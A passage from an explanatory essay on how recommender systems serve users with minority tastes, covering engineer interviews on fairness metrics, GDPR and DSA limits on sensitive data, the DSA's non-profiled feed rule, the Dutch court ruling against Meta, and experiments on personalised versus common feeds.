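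The number of groups was one of the main obstacles. Most published metrics are designed for a handful of groups, but the engineers described thousands, many with very little data. In a typical project, they wrote more than five new metrics. They were also wary of corrections from academic research, because a sudden drop in a live system's performance would be a disaster.

All the companies had specialist fairness teams, but these usually joined after the model was live, and most engineers could decide whether to follow their advice. Legal teams were involved from the start and told engineers which sensitive attributes they couldn't use. The engineers liked how clear those rules were. An organisation like this will find it easier to remove a sensitive label than to check whether the people it describes are getting worse recommendations.

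The interviews took place in 2022, so practice may have changed, and 11 people can't represent an industry. But the interviews suggest that a loss might persist even when it is bad under every welfare rule, because someone has to look for it first and the metrics the company already tracks may not show it.

### Sensitive data

Data-protection law can also limit group-aware policies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a platform generally needs explicit consent or another specific exemption to use "special categories" of data, which include data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is stricter about advertising and, according to the European Parliament's summary, bans platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people with sensitive data.

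Most minority tastes have nothing to do with these categories, and a platform can serve fans of board games without learning anything sensitive. But grouping users who watch sermons, or videos about living with HIV, may reveal as much about them as an explicit label would. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warned about such inferences in guidelines on the two laws (EDPB, 2025). It also raised the possibility that recommending specific content could sometimes count as an automated decision with serious consequences for a person.

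A platform that doesn't know its users' ethnicity can't directly check whether one ethnic group gets worse service. It can still use methods that don't need this information, such as giving more weight to badly served users, but it won't know which ethnic groups benefit.

A recommender without sensitive labels can still learn from what each person watches. A law against profiling removes much more.

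### The return of the common feed

Article 38 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests or behaviour, as a personalised recommender does.

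In October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam became the first court to rule on these feeds. It ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to remember the user's choice, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, had sued because Facebook and Instagram made that feed hard to find and kept switching people back to the profiled one. The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Meta changed its Dutch apps in January 2026. In March, an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty, and Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, has filed a similar complaint in Belgium about YouTube.

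In the 80/20 population, how much a user loses by using this right depends on her taste. Suppose the profiled feed gives each group its favourite and the non-profiled feed shows everyone A. A majority user who switches to the non-profiled feed still gets 1.0, but a minority user drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so she gives up nearly all the value she got from the service in exchange for privacy.

The law doesn't specify how platforms should rank items without profiling, so designers must again choose between A and C, and decide whether to pair A with B on a longer page.

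A feed can also avoid profiling without ignoring differences between groups. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) describes the Dutch option as a chronological feed. If that feed contains posts from accounts the user follows, a user with minority preferences still sees what she has asked for, but she loses the system's help in finding anything new. That loss is likely to be greater for short videos, where people rely on the platform to find things for them.

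Experiments that compare personalised with common recommendations give some idea of what personalisation does. Removing personal data in the Alibaba experiment cut purchases by 81% (Harvard Business Review, 2024). *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found that readers of a news site who got personalised recommendations saw and clicked on less popular articles than a control group without them, and that the difference was larger for more active readers. In both cases the common list favoured popular items, as the models predict, but neither experiment followed people with a shared minority taste. Alibaba's customers also had no choice, whereas the DSA lets minority users keep the profiled feed.

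A feed that closely follows a person's rare interest isn't always good for that person. In a field experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that personalisation increased listening but narrowed the range of what each person heard. In November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's personalised feed can draw people into endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

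It is still unknown how many people use the non-profiled option. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on how often users switch, and Fabbri considers it an open question whether people will use the control they now have. Who switches could matter as much as how many do. The EDPB guidelines limit the collection of personal data while the non-profiled feed is on, so the recommender has less data to learn from when someone leaves the profiled feed. If people with a rare taste are the most likely to leave, its recommendations will get worse for those who share that taste and stay.
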